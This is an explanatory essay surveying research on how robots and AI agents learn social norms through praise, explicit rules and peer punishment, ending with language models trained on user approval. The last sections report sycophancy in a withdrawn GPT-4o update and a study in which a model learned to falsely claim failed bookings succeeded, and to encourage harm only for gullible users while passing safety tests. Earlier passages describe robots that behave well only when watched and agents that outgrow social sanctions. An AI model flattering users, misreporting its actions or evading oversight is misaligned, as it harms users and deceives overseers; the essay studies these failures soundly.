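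A child who usually puts away two toys gets praise for putting away five. A month later, five is normal, and putting away two gets a frown. A robot that averaged such reactions would have praise and indifference on record for putting away five toys, and might conclude that five was only moderately good. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for teachers who behave like this. It treats each response as an estimate of the advantage of an action,

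A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the return the learner can expect if it takes action a now and then behaves as usual, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start. If its usual conduct is worth 2, an action worth 5 has an advantage of +3. Once its usual conduct is worth 5, that action has an advantage of 0, and an action worth 2 has one of −3.

COACH makes an action more likely after a positive response and less likely after a negative one, in proportion to the strength of the response. It changes nothing when there is no response, so habits survive when the teacher stops praising them. Habits can fade in a program that counts silence as a reward of zero. Loftin and colleagues modelled one such program on Cobot, a chat-room agent from 2001 that learned from its users.

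MacGlashan and colleagues report that COACH settles on a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, provided that the feedback depends on the policy as they describe. In a case study, a human trainer also used COACH to teach a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, several behaviours, including finding its way and following, and built some of them from simpler ones. The case study provides little evidence of how an ordinary family would manage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the method to a learner whose only input was the raw image from the computer game Minecraft.

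That later work treats human feedback as an unbiased estimate of the advantage, so a teacher's errors should cancel out over time. Accidental button presses may cancel out. In Loftin and colleagues' volunteer studies, about 8.5 per cent of explicit responses were mistakes, and some people said they had hit the wrong button. But a teacher who likes being flattered errs consistently in one direction, and more feedback from her doesn't correct the errors.

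COACH also needs a teacher who knows what the robot usually does, because she judges each act against that. MacGlashan and colleagues say this needs further study, since a person's idea of the robot's policy may differ from its actual policy. The difference could be large if the robot behaves well only when people are around. Its owner would see an honest robot and stop praising its honesty, and would never respond to what it does when he is out.

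### Knowing what the teacher wants

The programs that people taught most successfully don't try to collect praise. They start with a list of behaviours that the teacher might have in mind and a probability for each. After every response, they multiply the probability of each behaviour by the chance that a teacher who wanted it would have responded that way:

new probability ∝ old probability × P(response | action, behaviour wanted)

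The sign ∝ means that the program then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the door example, praise for a step forward makes "go to the door" more likely, and praise for the same step again makes it more likely still. The program gains only information from praise, so it has no reason to go back for more, or to flatter or deceive the teacher.

This method seems to suit human teachers best, but it works only because the designers have already built the program to obey. Like Turing's machine, which does its homework when told, the program does whatever it infers the teacher most probably wants. She only has to teach it what that is. If she wants something cruel, the program will infer that from her praise and do it.

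These learners also never had a reason to disobey. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out rewards that didn't come from the teacher, though they mention that a real dog might enjoy playing in the flower bed. The learner's only goal was to do what its teacher had in mind, so g in the compliance inequality was zero. A dog that likes flower beds could learn from a single scolding exactly where its owner wants it to walk, and still go back to the flowers once she goes indoors.

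## Robots that store norms as explicit rules

A robot that learns from praise usually stores what it learns across thousands of numbers that nobody can read. Some roboticists instead have the robot record norms as a list of rules and check the list before it acts. Anyone can then read the robot's norms and compare them with its behavior, whereas psychologists studying children have to rely on what the children say about themselves.

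### Learning who owns what

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built such a system for Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. The system keeps a list of general rules, such as "forbid trash if ownedBy any", meaning the robot must not throw away anything that belongs to somebody. It also keeps a list of exceptions and examples for single objects, such as a pencil that Blake wants left alone, and it estimates how likely each person is to own each object. The robot may do anything that no rule or example forbids.

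Ordinary speech often mixes these kinds of information. If a robot reaches for a mug and someone calls out "Don't, that's Casey's!", the robot has to work out that the mug is Casey's, that it must not pick up this mug, and that the second follows from the first.

The robot estimates ownership from an object's position, its colour and the last time each person handled it. It can also reason backwards from a prohibition with Bayes' rule:

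P(A owns it | forbidden) = P(forbidden | A owns it) × P(A owns it) / P(forbidden)

Suppose a robot estimates a 30 per cent chance that Alexis owns a mug and, independently, a 10 per cent chance that Blake does. The chance that at least one of them owns it is then 37 per cent. If the robot's only rule about throwing things away protects owned objects, and someone tells it not to throw the mug away, the chance that Alexis owns the mug rises to 0.30 / 0.37, or 81 per cent.

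An objection might also mean that the robot lacks a rule. Under a heuristic from Tan and colleagues, the robot looks for new rules if more than 10 per cent of what people have told it conflicts with its existing ones. Otherwise, it keeps its existing rules and revises its beliefs about who owns what.

To find a new rule, the program starts with one that forbids the action on every object. It then adds conditions, such as "if it is red", until the rule covers the forbidden object and as few permitted ones as possible. When somebody permits an act that a rule forbids, the program adds an exception to the rule. People can also state a rule directly. The program may narrow a stated rule to fit earlier examples, but it doesn't widen it, because someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only while she is using it but hardly ever means everyone's stuff.

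The researchers tested this in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five blocks each, and five had no owner. The program had to discover that it must not throw away owned blocks, pick up the second person's blocks or collect red ones. It learned what was allowed for some of the blocks, and the researchers measured how often its rules gave the right answer, averaged over 100 trials:

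| Share of permissions given | 100% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners known for certain | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Owners known with 40–80% certainty | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |
| No rules, everything allowed | 58.3% | 58.3% | 58.3% |

The last row shows that a robot with no norms would be right more than half the time, because many of the acts were allowed. On a stricter measure, which gives no credit for correctly allowing an act, the program scored only about 0.52 out of 1 when it had a quarter of the permissions.

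When the robot knew for certain who owned each object and had at least half of the permissions, the rules it wrote generally meant the same as the real ones. With less information, they often meant something different. For example, a robot might leave one person's blocks alone because they are on the left of the table. It would behave correctly until she moved them, so watching it would not reveal the mistake before then. A person who read its rules could find the mistake and correct it in a sentence.

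In another test, the program had to collect or throw away every block except those its norms protected, and it was corrected after each mistake. It averaged about 6.3 mistakes in each task. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have made 8.75 when collecting and 15 when throwing away.

The real Baxter learned from the reprimand "No Baxter, that's mine!" not to discard an object belonging to a user called Xuan. When a second user, Jake, told it to throw the object away, it refused and apologised. Its rule applies whether or not Xuan is watching, so the chance of being caught, p in the compliance inequality, doesn't affect its behaviour. This is an advantage over a robot that learns to avoid scoldings. But Baxter followed the norm because its designers had connected its list of rules to its actions, as Turing connected orders to homework, and because it had nothing to gain from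 breaking the norm.

### Norms as answers and as rewards

In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) drove Pepper, a humanoid robot on wheels, to ten places on a university campus, including libraries, kitchens and bathrooms. Pepper filmed each place and guessed what kind of place it was, correctly in 80 per cent of cases. It then asked up to three yes-or-no questions about which of its six actions, such as walking or talking loudly, were permitted there.

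Pepper stored each answer as an interval, where [1, 1] means certainly permitted and [0, 0] means certainly not permitted. In one library the experimenter said that talking quietly was not permitted, and in the next that it was, so the interval became [0, 0.5]. The robot had recorded the disagreement but had no information about what made the two libraries different.

Pepper also learned that it must not "watch", meaning take pictures, in a bathroom. It recognises a bathroom by filming it, so it has to break this norm to find out that the norm applies. Ayub and Wagner left the choice of actions for later work, so Pepper has not yet had to act on the norms it learned, like a child who has said how many stickers one should give but has never had any to share.

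Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, used stated norms to reward a learner, a simulated robot called Robby that has to get batteries from a shop. In the hardest single-robot version, a separate program checks five norms: Robby must take the right goods, pay at the till, leave by the door, take the goods before paying, and pay before leaving. Robby earns a reward of 0.2 for each norm it fulfils and another 1 for fulfilling all five.

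If Robby took the batteries and left without paying, it would still earn 0.4 for taking the right goods and using the door. Honest shopping earns almost 2, after a small deduction for time, but a learner that has found the door but not the till may settle on theft. To prevent this, Tomic and colleagues either stopped all further rewards after a violation or ended the attempt there. With these rewards, the learner improved steadily. In an earlier version with fewer norms, a learner rewarded only for perfect conduct failed in almost all of ten trials, unless the program hid everything in the shop that was irrelevant to the norms.

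The norms remain in the program that gives the rewards. Robby itself acquires trained habits, which are as hard to read as those of any other network. When the researchers moved a policy trained in the shop to a factory robot, they mapped "paying" to leaving a box at a disposal hatch, and the policy usually completed the task. It had learned the order of the actions but nothing about the purpose of paying.

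### How a robot breaks a norm it holds

A robot whose actions are controlled by readable rules can still break them, for instance because it weighs them against each other. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) gave a simulated vacuum cleaner four norms. It should keep the rooms clean (weight 1), not talk to people who are already talking (5), not get damaged (200) and not let people get injured (40,000). When it can't keep them all, it may suspend some, and it incurs a penalty equal to a norm's weight for every step that norm is suspended. It discounts later penalties as a reward learner discounts later rewards (γ = 0.99), and looks for the course of action with the lowest expected total.

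In one scenario, broken glass lies on the floor, and a person enters the room with probability 0.125 at each step. Leaving the glass for one step carries an expected penalty of 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming it damages the robot, which carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums.

But suppose the glass is in a storeroom, where the chance that anybody ever steps on it is 0.2 per cent. Leaving it there then carries a penalty of 180, made up of 80 for the risk of injury and 100 for a room that is never clean in the long run, and the robot leaves it. The norm against injury has by far the greatest weight on its list, yet the robot accepts a small risk to a person to avoid damage to itself. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's design, no ordinary reward can justify breaking a norm, but the robot's own safety is also a norm.

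A strict ranking would prevent this trade. The robot would consider its own damage only when choosing between options that were equally safe for people. Researchers have begun to test agents on ranked norms. The *MoralityGym* (2026) benchmark does this with trolley problems, in which an agent can, for instance, push someone or throw a switch. But nearly everything a robot does in a home carries some tiny risk to people. A robot vacuum cleaner with a strict ranking might never leave its dock, because someone could always trip over it.

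Norms can also conflict directly. In another scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but she may be on the phone. The penalty for interrupting her is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, because the interruption comes one step later and there is an 80 per cent chance that she is still talking. The robot then leaves the glass where it is, which adds a penalty of 100. The total of 103.96 is less than the 200 for vacuuming. Most people would forgive the interruption, but they might be less happy that the glass would still be there when a visitor arrived who hadn't been warned.

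Sometimes a robot has the right norm but gets the facts wrong. Tan and colleagues say that a cleaning robot should throw out an empty can but not a cherished photograph. Their system treats recent handling as a sign of ownership, so a photograph that nobody has touched for a year may look ownerless. The user also sets how sure the robot must be that a norm applies before it follows it. If the threshold is 80 per cent and the robot is 75 per cent sure that an object has an owner, it throws the object away, even though three out of four such objects have owners if its estimates are accurate.

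Finally, a person's claim may override the norm. Baxter refused to throw away Xuan's object, but did so after Jake claimed that it was his alone and asked again. Tan and colleagues describe no check on whether such a claim is true, so a boy could get rid of his sister's diary by saying that it is his. Other orders are dangerous even though each part sounds harmless. Robohub's *why robots need to be able to say no* gives the example of a kitchen robot standing behind a chef when somebody tells it to lift a knife and walk forward.

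These examples involve very few norms. The time and memory needed by Kasenberg and Scheutz's method grow exponentially with the number of norms. With 20 norms, there are more than a million combinations of norms to keep or suspend at each step. The psychologist Bertram Malle speculates in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) that people know more norms than words. Language models can state far more norms than anyone could enter by hand, but they also break some of those norms.

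### Breaches that people would accept

People don't expect a decent person to follow every norm every time. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) lists five elements of moral competence: a system of norms, a moral vocabulary, moral thought and feeling, moral decisions and actions, and moral communication. Malle explained in a 2014 interview with Brown University that the vocabulary is partly for discussing violations of norms and justifying one's own. By this standard, a robot that interrupts a phone call to warn of broken glass may be more competent than one that waits for the call to end.

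One way to judge whether a breach is acceptable is to ask whether the robot could give its real reason to the person left worse off. "There is glass in the kitchen" would satisfy almost anybody on the phone. "I put your feet at a small risk to avoid the cost of my repair" would not satisfy the owner of the storeroom. When the robot throws away the photograph, it has an excuse but no justification, because it would have kept the photograph had it known. If it destroys the diary, most of the blame belongs to the boy who lied, though some belongs to the designers who let the robot accept any claim from anyone.

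The test depends on the robot giving its real reason, and stored norms don't guarantee that it will. At every step, the vacuum cleaner reinterprets which norms it kept and suspended in the past, looking for the account with the lowest total penalty. A justification drawn from this record would be biased in the robot's favor.

People may not notice when a robot cites a norm that had no effect on its decision. *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study by Malle and Elizabeth Phillips of robots in moral dilemmas. The robots kept people's trust and drew less blame when they justified their decisions by norms than when they correctly explained what had caused them. A robot trained on people's approval could therefore learn to cite norms whether or not they had affected its decisions.

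The same concern about reasons applies when a robot refuses a command. A robot that says only that its arms are too weak to throw hot coffee at someone implies that it would do so if it were stronger. Hanson and colleagues showed people videos in which someone tells Nao, a small humanoid robot, to push, drop or throw a cup at a woman. The videos varied in whether the cup was empty or held water or hot coffee, and in how much the command strained the robot's physical abilities. Participants chose how the robot should refuse. The results suggest that it should consistently mention the norm, while the need to mention its physical limits depends on the case.

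### When the norm itself is bad

Whole societies have kept terrible norms. Critics of norm-compliant robots point out that white Americans generally supported racial segregation for much of the country's history. A robot that learned from them who could sit where would have kept the norm even when nobody was watching and even to its own disadvantage. All the safeguards against breaking norms would have made the robot more harmful.

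Explicit rules help because a reader can find an unjust rule and delete it, which is much harder to do in a trained network. But somebody has to recognise the rule as unjust, and the people who taught it to the robot are the least likely to do so. Fixed prohibitions, such as one on killing, would stop some of the worst cases, but they also give designers power over how other people live. For example, a company could build a robot that refuses to answer anyone who swears.

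Malle says a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn does. The comparison leaves out that some children grow up to reject what their community taught them, and that norms often improve because of these people. Baxter changes a rule only when somebody gives it a new instruction or permission.

A community may also misreport its own norms. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many students disliked heavy drinking but believed that their fellow students approved of it, so they drank too. A robot that learned from their behaviour would store a norm that many of them would rather drop, and by following it, the robot would appear to support it too. The best remedy is to ask people privately what they want and what they think others want, and compare the answers. Pepper asked one person what was permitted, which cannot reveal a gap between the two.

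Norms also change, and the first people to abandon a norm look the same as people who are breaking it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, handshakes went from polite to dangerous within weeks. A robot that revises its rules quickly will copy ordinary rudeness, but one that revises them slowly will keep offering handshakes long after people have stopped. Setting the 10 per cent limit in Baxter's system involves the same trade-off. If a family decides that nothing may go in the bin until someone has sorted the recycling, the robot may at first conclude that all the empty tins belong to someone.

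A bad norm can do more damage if the robot also applies it to other people. Tan and colleagues note that their system learns norms only for its own actions, so Baxter would not object if Jake threw the object away himself. But the robot's norms can still affect other people, because anyone who depends on it to fetch and carry has to live with its refusals.

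## Simulated agents that punish one another

Human groups, unlike Baxter, maintain their norms largely by reacting when members break them. In a simulation, researchers can switch those reactions on and off to see what changes. Three studies have done this in small artificial worlds where agents look for food and can hurt one another.

### A taboo on poisonous berries

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) put eight agents at a time into a flat world full of berries. An agent gets 4 points for each berry it eats. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to act, after which each berry the agent eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it can hardly learn which one did the damage. People have the same difficulty with some foods,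 such as maize, which harms their health over the years unless they first soak it in an alkaline solution. Many cultures soak it without knowing why.

Each agent is a separate neural network that sees only the pixels around it and learns by trial and error to increase its reward over time. It can fire a beam at another agent, which takes 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target.

Some populations had no rules. In others, pink berries were taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not, and whoever hit it with the beam received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. In a third set of populations, a harmless berry was taboo as well, with the same consequences.

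Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison. Agents in the other two conditions did, and their groups earned more in total, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that the groups with the pointless extra taboo earned the most in the middle of training, with a clear advantage in the fourth and fifth periods and a weaker one in the sixth.

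The order in which agents learned explains this. They first stopped shooting innocent agents, then became good at hitting offenders, and began to avoid taboo berries only once offenders were regularly hit. Chasing an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so agents that practised on eaters of the harmless berry also got better at punishing eaters of the poisonous one. Among the 15 populations with only the poison taboo, those that punished more early in training spent much less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could be due to chance.

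### A norm that nobody wrote

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) left the agents to work out which berries were taboo, whereas Köster and colleagues chose the taboo berries in advance. In one of their two games, sixteen agents share a field of red, green and blue berries and can replant any berry in another colour. Berries of one colour grow faster the more of the field that colour covers, so a field of one colour yields three times as much as an even mixture. Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half prefer green in the same way. The agents therefore have to settle on a colour, and each would rather eat while the others plant. In the second game, apples grow only if the agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other.

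Every agent has a second network, a classifier, that looks at a picture of another agent and estimates the probability that the group would punish it. The classifier learns from every occasion in the game when one agent could have zapped another, including those its owner didn't witness. The agent then receives a bonus on top of its food:

+α for zapping when the classifier's estimate is at least 0.5

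−2α for zapping when it is lower

The value of α was 0.2 in the berry game and 1 in the cleaning game. The bonus rewards agents for punishing as the group does, but not for following the norm. They learn to follow it because a zap freezes them for 25 steps, and a second zap soon afterwards takes away 10 points.

Vinitsky and colleagues compared these agents with ordinary learners without a classifier, in 20 runs of the berry game and 10 of the cleaning game. Groups with the classifier were more likely to agree on a colour or a kind of pollution, and they collected more food. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped. Every classifier learned an accidental pattern in the early, random punishments, and the agents then enforced it.

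### Bad moods

Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025), in *Normative Feeling*, used evolution instead of learning. One hundred agents eat from a common store that refills by an average of 10 units a step, varying between 0 and 20. Each agent burns 0.1 units a step, so the average supply is just enough for all of them. An agent dies if its energy falls below zero, and one with more than 10 units shares its energy with a copy of itself that may carry mutations.

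Each agent also has a mood, a number that changes with events such as gaining energy, going hungry or seeing others suffer punishment. The mood affects how much the agent tries to eat:

amount = usual amount + w × mood

Evolution sets the usual amount, the weight w and the effect of each event on mood, so the researchers didn't decide beforehand whether a bad mood should make an agent eat more or less.

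The simulation ran 1,000 times with agents that only competed for food and 1,000 times with agents that could also punish one another. A punishing agent looked at what the previous ten agents had eaten and took 0.6 units from any that had eaten more than it tolerated, losing 0.06 units itself. Without punishment, agents evolved to eat more when they were losing energy. Every population ended up close to maximum greed, and populations grew in good times and then collapsed. With punishment, agents tended to eat less when they were losing energy, because a loss often meant that others had punished them. They also tended to eat less when they saw others being punished.

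Populations with punishment settled on many different levels of eating. The variance between their averages was 0.038, compared with 0.002 under competition. Populations that punished heavily avoided the cycle of growth and collapse, but they lost so much energy to punishment that they stayed very small.

In all three simulations, punishment works by penalizing the offender soon after the offence. Without it, an agent has little reason to stop, because the harm from poison comes late and the harm from an empty store falls on everybody. If punishment happens often enough, agents learn to behave differently, or selection removes those that don't respond. In the compliance inequality, p × s + c > g, the other agents determine p and s.

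### When breaches go unseen

A taboo berry in Köster and colleagues' world is worth at most 4 points, and a punished agent loses 35. An agent with no internal penalty for eating the berry therefore does better to leave it alone if it expects punishment for more than 4/35, or about 11 per cent, of its breaches. The agents can reach this rate fairly easily because an offender changes colour and stays that way until another agent punishes it. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents take on the colour of their latest work and turn grey when they have only been eating. The researchers compare this to scolding a child with chocolate all over its face for stealing a cookie, without having seen the theft.

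Bystanders also learn from the punishments they see. In the cleaning game, Vinitsky and colleagues tried classifiers that learned only from what their own agent had witnessed. Groups of agents with these classifiers did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as groups whose classifiers learned from every punishment. This may be because agents with fewer examples form a less accurate idea of the norm.

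The agents also learned to avoid being mistaken for free-riders. In an earlier version of the berry game, once most of the field was one colour, there was little left to plant, and even agents that had done their share turned grey when they ate. They responded by rapidly recolouring berries. Vinitsky and colleagues then changed the game so that agents in such a field kept their colour for longer. The agents that recoloured berries were innocent, but a free-rider could use the same trick, and a household robot that copies its owner's letters shows no visible sign of it.

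### The price of punishing

In Köster and colleagues' world, an agent that punishes an offender gains 15 points, almost the value of four berries, but only because the environment rewards punishment. Without that reward, the agent would lose 20 points, or five berries, for a benefit it had to share with everyone. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that punishment would evolve, because they gave their agents a large reward for it. Vinitsky and colleagues' bonus serves the same purpose as this reward.

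Anagnou and colleagues' agents get no reward for punishing, but each punishment harms the punisher only a tenth as much as the target. Even so, only some of the populations evolved a high level of punishment. In a family, the main burdens of punishing are time and unpleasantness, and a tired parent may ignore a robot's tenth interruption. A breach that people see and ignore has the same effect on the robot as one they never see, so both lower p.

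Sanctions that use less energy would help, and Anagnou and colleagues suggest that punishment can lead to them. Once agents have evolved to eat less in a bad mood, another agent could restrain them with a signal that lowers their mood, such as a shout, without any agent having to lose energy.

Their evidence for this is indirect. They artificially raised every agent's mood at intervals, and the agents ate more on average, although not every population responded the same way. They did not simulate shouting or test whether it would keep working without physical punishment behind it. They leave this to future work and warn that agents might evolve to ignore shouting, or shout at others just to get more food. *Punish and Voice*, a 2013 study of people playing a game about contributions to a common fund, reports that punishment increases cooperation when it comes with a message about the norm.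 That is evidence for adding words to punishment, not for replacing it.

### An agent that outgrows its group

Suppose breaking a norm gains an agent 3, and the agent grows strong enough to cut the cost of a sanction from 10 to 2. For a household robot, this might happen when it can charge itself, order its own spare parts and find company elsewhere, so that it loses much less if the family shuns it. These are the shares of breaches that others must catch and punish to keep it compliant:

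| Internal cost of the breach | Sanction costs 10 | Sanction costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 30% | Even 100% is too little |
| 2 | More than 10% | More than 50% |
| 4 | None | None |

An agent with no internal penalty for breaking the norm will now break it even when everyone is watching, because it gains 3 and loses only 2, so better surveillance can't prevent this. Five members of the group could each impose a sanction, which would bring the total penalty back to 10, but the group would then lose five times as much by punishing.

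A sanction can still deter after such a reduction if it was originally far heavier than necessary. If an agent in Köster and colleagues' world cut its loss from the beam to a fifth, from 35 points to 7, the others would have to punish 57 per cent of its breaches instead of 11 per cent to deter it.

A strong agent can also retaliate. Suppose an offender hits back half of the time, and the punisher loses 35 whenever it does. The punisher's expected result is then 15 − 0.5 × 35 = −2.5, so it does better not to punish. Retaliation protects the offender by lowering p, even if the sanction would still hurt.

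Together, these calculations support an argument against relying on social pressure to keep a machine safe. The pressure works because the agent needs something the others can withhold or take away. A more capable agent needs the others less, so the pressure is weakest on the machines that could do the most harm.

None of the three studies tests this directly, because none makes some agents stronger than others or measures retaliation, but two of their results come close. Anagnou and colleagues point out that an agent can accept the punishment and eat enough to make up for it. By their numbers, an agent that angers one neighbour loses 0.6, so it comes out ahead if it gains an extra 0.7 by being greedy. Vinitsky and colleagues reduced the penalty for zapping against the norm from 2 to 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple, so an agent could profit by attacking a well-behaved neighbour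 to get one. The group's return fell slightly but stayed above that of ordinary learners. However, the reduced penalty was part of the agents' built-in motivation, and the researchers also lowered the reward for proper punishment.

### What remains when punishment stops

Defenders of a social upbringing can reply that the robot's family has to punish it only while it is weak. If early punishment leaves a lasting disposition, the robot will have an internal penalty for breaking norms by the time it is strong. The last row of the table shows how much this would help.

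Köster and colleagues have some evidence for this reply. They took agents from different stages of training, switched off learning, and put each one alone in a room with a single berry for 30 steps. Agents trained under a taboo avoided forbidden berries, including the harmless one, although nobody was there to punish them.

Agents that only calculated their risk of punishment would have behaved the same way, although the behaviour looks like internalisation. During training, an offender kept its colour until it was punished, so an agent that ate a taboo berry in private could still be punished when it next met another agent. The agents could also no longer learn, so they could not discover that punishment had ended.

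Vinitsky and colleagues found that maintaining a norm is difficult even while punishment continues. They stopped training each classifier after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When they let training continue in the cleaning game, the group's return rose quickly and then fell. They don't know why, but one possibility is that once nobody broke the norm, the classifiers received no new examples of breaches and lost the ability to recognise them, so the old behaviour could return.

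The mood response in Anagnou and colleagues' agents is more durable in one way, because the agents inherit it and can't unlearn it during their lives. But their descendants can lose it. The populations that only competed became greedy, which suggests that a population whose members stopped punishing one another would eventually become greedy too.

A better test would let trained agents continue learning after all punishment stopped, and measure how long they followed the norm. None of the three studies reports such a test. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* proposes a similar measure for people, in which a motive counts as more intrinsic the less compliance depends on outside reward. The norm would probably fade in a learner that only maximises return, as it would in a robot trained like Heyes's Victorian child.

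### Enforcing the wrong thing

Punishment will sustain a bad norm as firmly as a good one. Köster and colleagues' agents earned the same 15 points for punishing someone who had eaten a harmless berry as for punishing someone who had eaten a poisonous one, and they learned to avoid both berries. The researchers cite a 1992 paper by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson titled "Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups".

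Some of Vinitsky and colleagues' groups settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If an even mixture of colours yields one berry at a time and agents eat whatever grows, the mixture is worth about 1.3 points to the average agent. An all-blue field yields three berries worth 1 point each, for a total of 3, while an all-red or all-green field is worth 4.5. The blue groups therefore earned a third less than they could have. They still did much better than they would have without an agreement, and an agent that started planting red on its own risked punishment. Vinitsky and colleagues add that in some games their design might select only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

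Groups of language models can also develop habits that no member started with. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Populations came to agree on one name without central direction. A population could strongly favour a particular name even when its agents showed no such preference individually, and a committed minority could make the rest abandon an established name.

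These conventions were about names, and no agent punished another for behavior it disapproved of, so the experiment doesn't show how language models would enforce a moral norm. It does show that a developer who tests agents one at a time can miss a bias that appears only when many of them interact.

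## Language models trained on approval, and the proposal to raise them instead

In April 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had been training it partly on their approval. This is probably the largest trial of social reward so far.

A chatbot like ChatGPT begins as a network that learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Its developers then train it on example answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning, with scores for the model's answers as the reward. Approval usually becomes part of the training at this last stage.

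### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, and four days later began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them.

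OpenAI scores an answer on many things, such as whether it is correct and safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified reward with invented numbers shows how that can happen:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

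Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.3 and quality has the remaining 0.7, the honest answer earns 0.85 and the flattering one 0.76. If approval's weight rises to 0.5, the honest answer earns 0.75 and the flattering one 0.80. The model can still identify the better answer, but training now pushes it towards the flattering one. This is the same compensation problem that Rolf, Crook and Steil found in a robot that needs company.

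OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI gives no experiment that separates the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the changes involving memory and fresher data. The ratings' share of the flattery is therefore uncertain.

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests before release measured it. The general tests of behaviour looked good. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. This trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured much the same reactions that the model had learned to produce.

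Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight, and to let faults such as deception or a bad personality block a release even when users' ratings look good.

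In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who enjoy a flattering answer and regret it a week later, but less with users who stay happy with a flatterer for years.

### Learning whom to manipulate

OpenAI's users all received the same model, and complaints came quickly. A model that flattered only the people who liked flattery would be harder to detect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced such a model in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

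The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developers had trained it to avoid harmful answers. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. After each round, the researchers trained the model towards conversations with high ratings and away from those with low ratings.

In one setting, users asked the model to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the tool and tended to give bad ratings when the model reported an error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and rewarded it for encouraging them, which it learned to do. In both settings, the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

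Most real people would not reward a therapist for this, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of simulated users who did. Even when only 2 per cent of users did, the model learned to recognise them from what it knew about them, and encouraged them while advising everyone else properly. It still did so when their descriptions no longer said they were gullible.

A tester who reads 50 conversations at random has a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one with such a user. A test that used only prompts from other people would not detect the problem. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity on this model, and its scores were no different from before training.

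Two remedies worked poorly. The researchers first mixed in ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. This hardly reduced the harm to vulnerable users, but it improved the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had a second language model discard harmful conversations before training. The booking assistant then stopped lying about bookings, but learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

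These results come from small models and simulated users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected approval and good conduct to conflict. Real users are more varied, but the argument Williams and colleagues make requires only a small minority of them to react this way. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the model normally has no information about the person who will rate it.

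In the compliance inequality, p × s normally discourages a breach. When a user rewards bad advice, s is negative, so social pressure encourages the breach and only the internal cost c can prevent it. Llama's safety training had given it something like an internal cost, since the model behaved almost entirely well at the start, but a few rounds of approval overcame that cost.

### How sycophantic models are now

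Developers have reduced sycophancy since 2025, at least by their own measurements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. After Anthropic added training data on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often on that subject as Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too.

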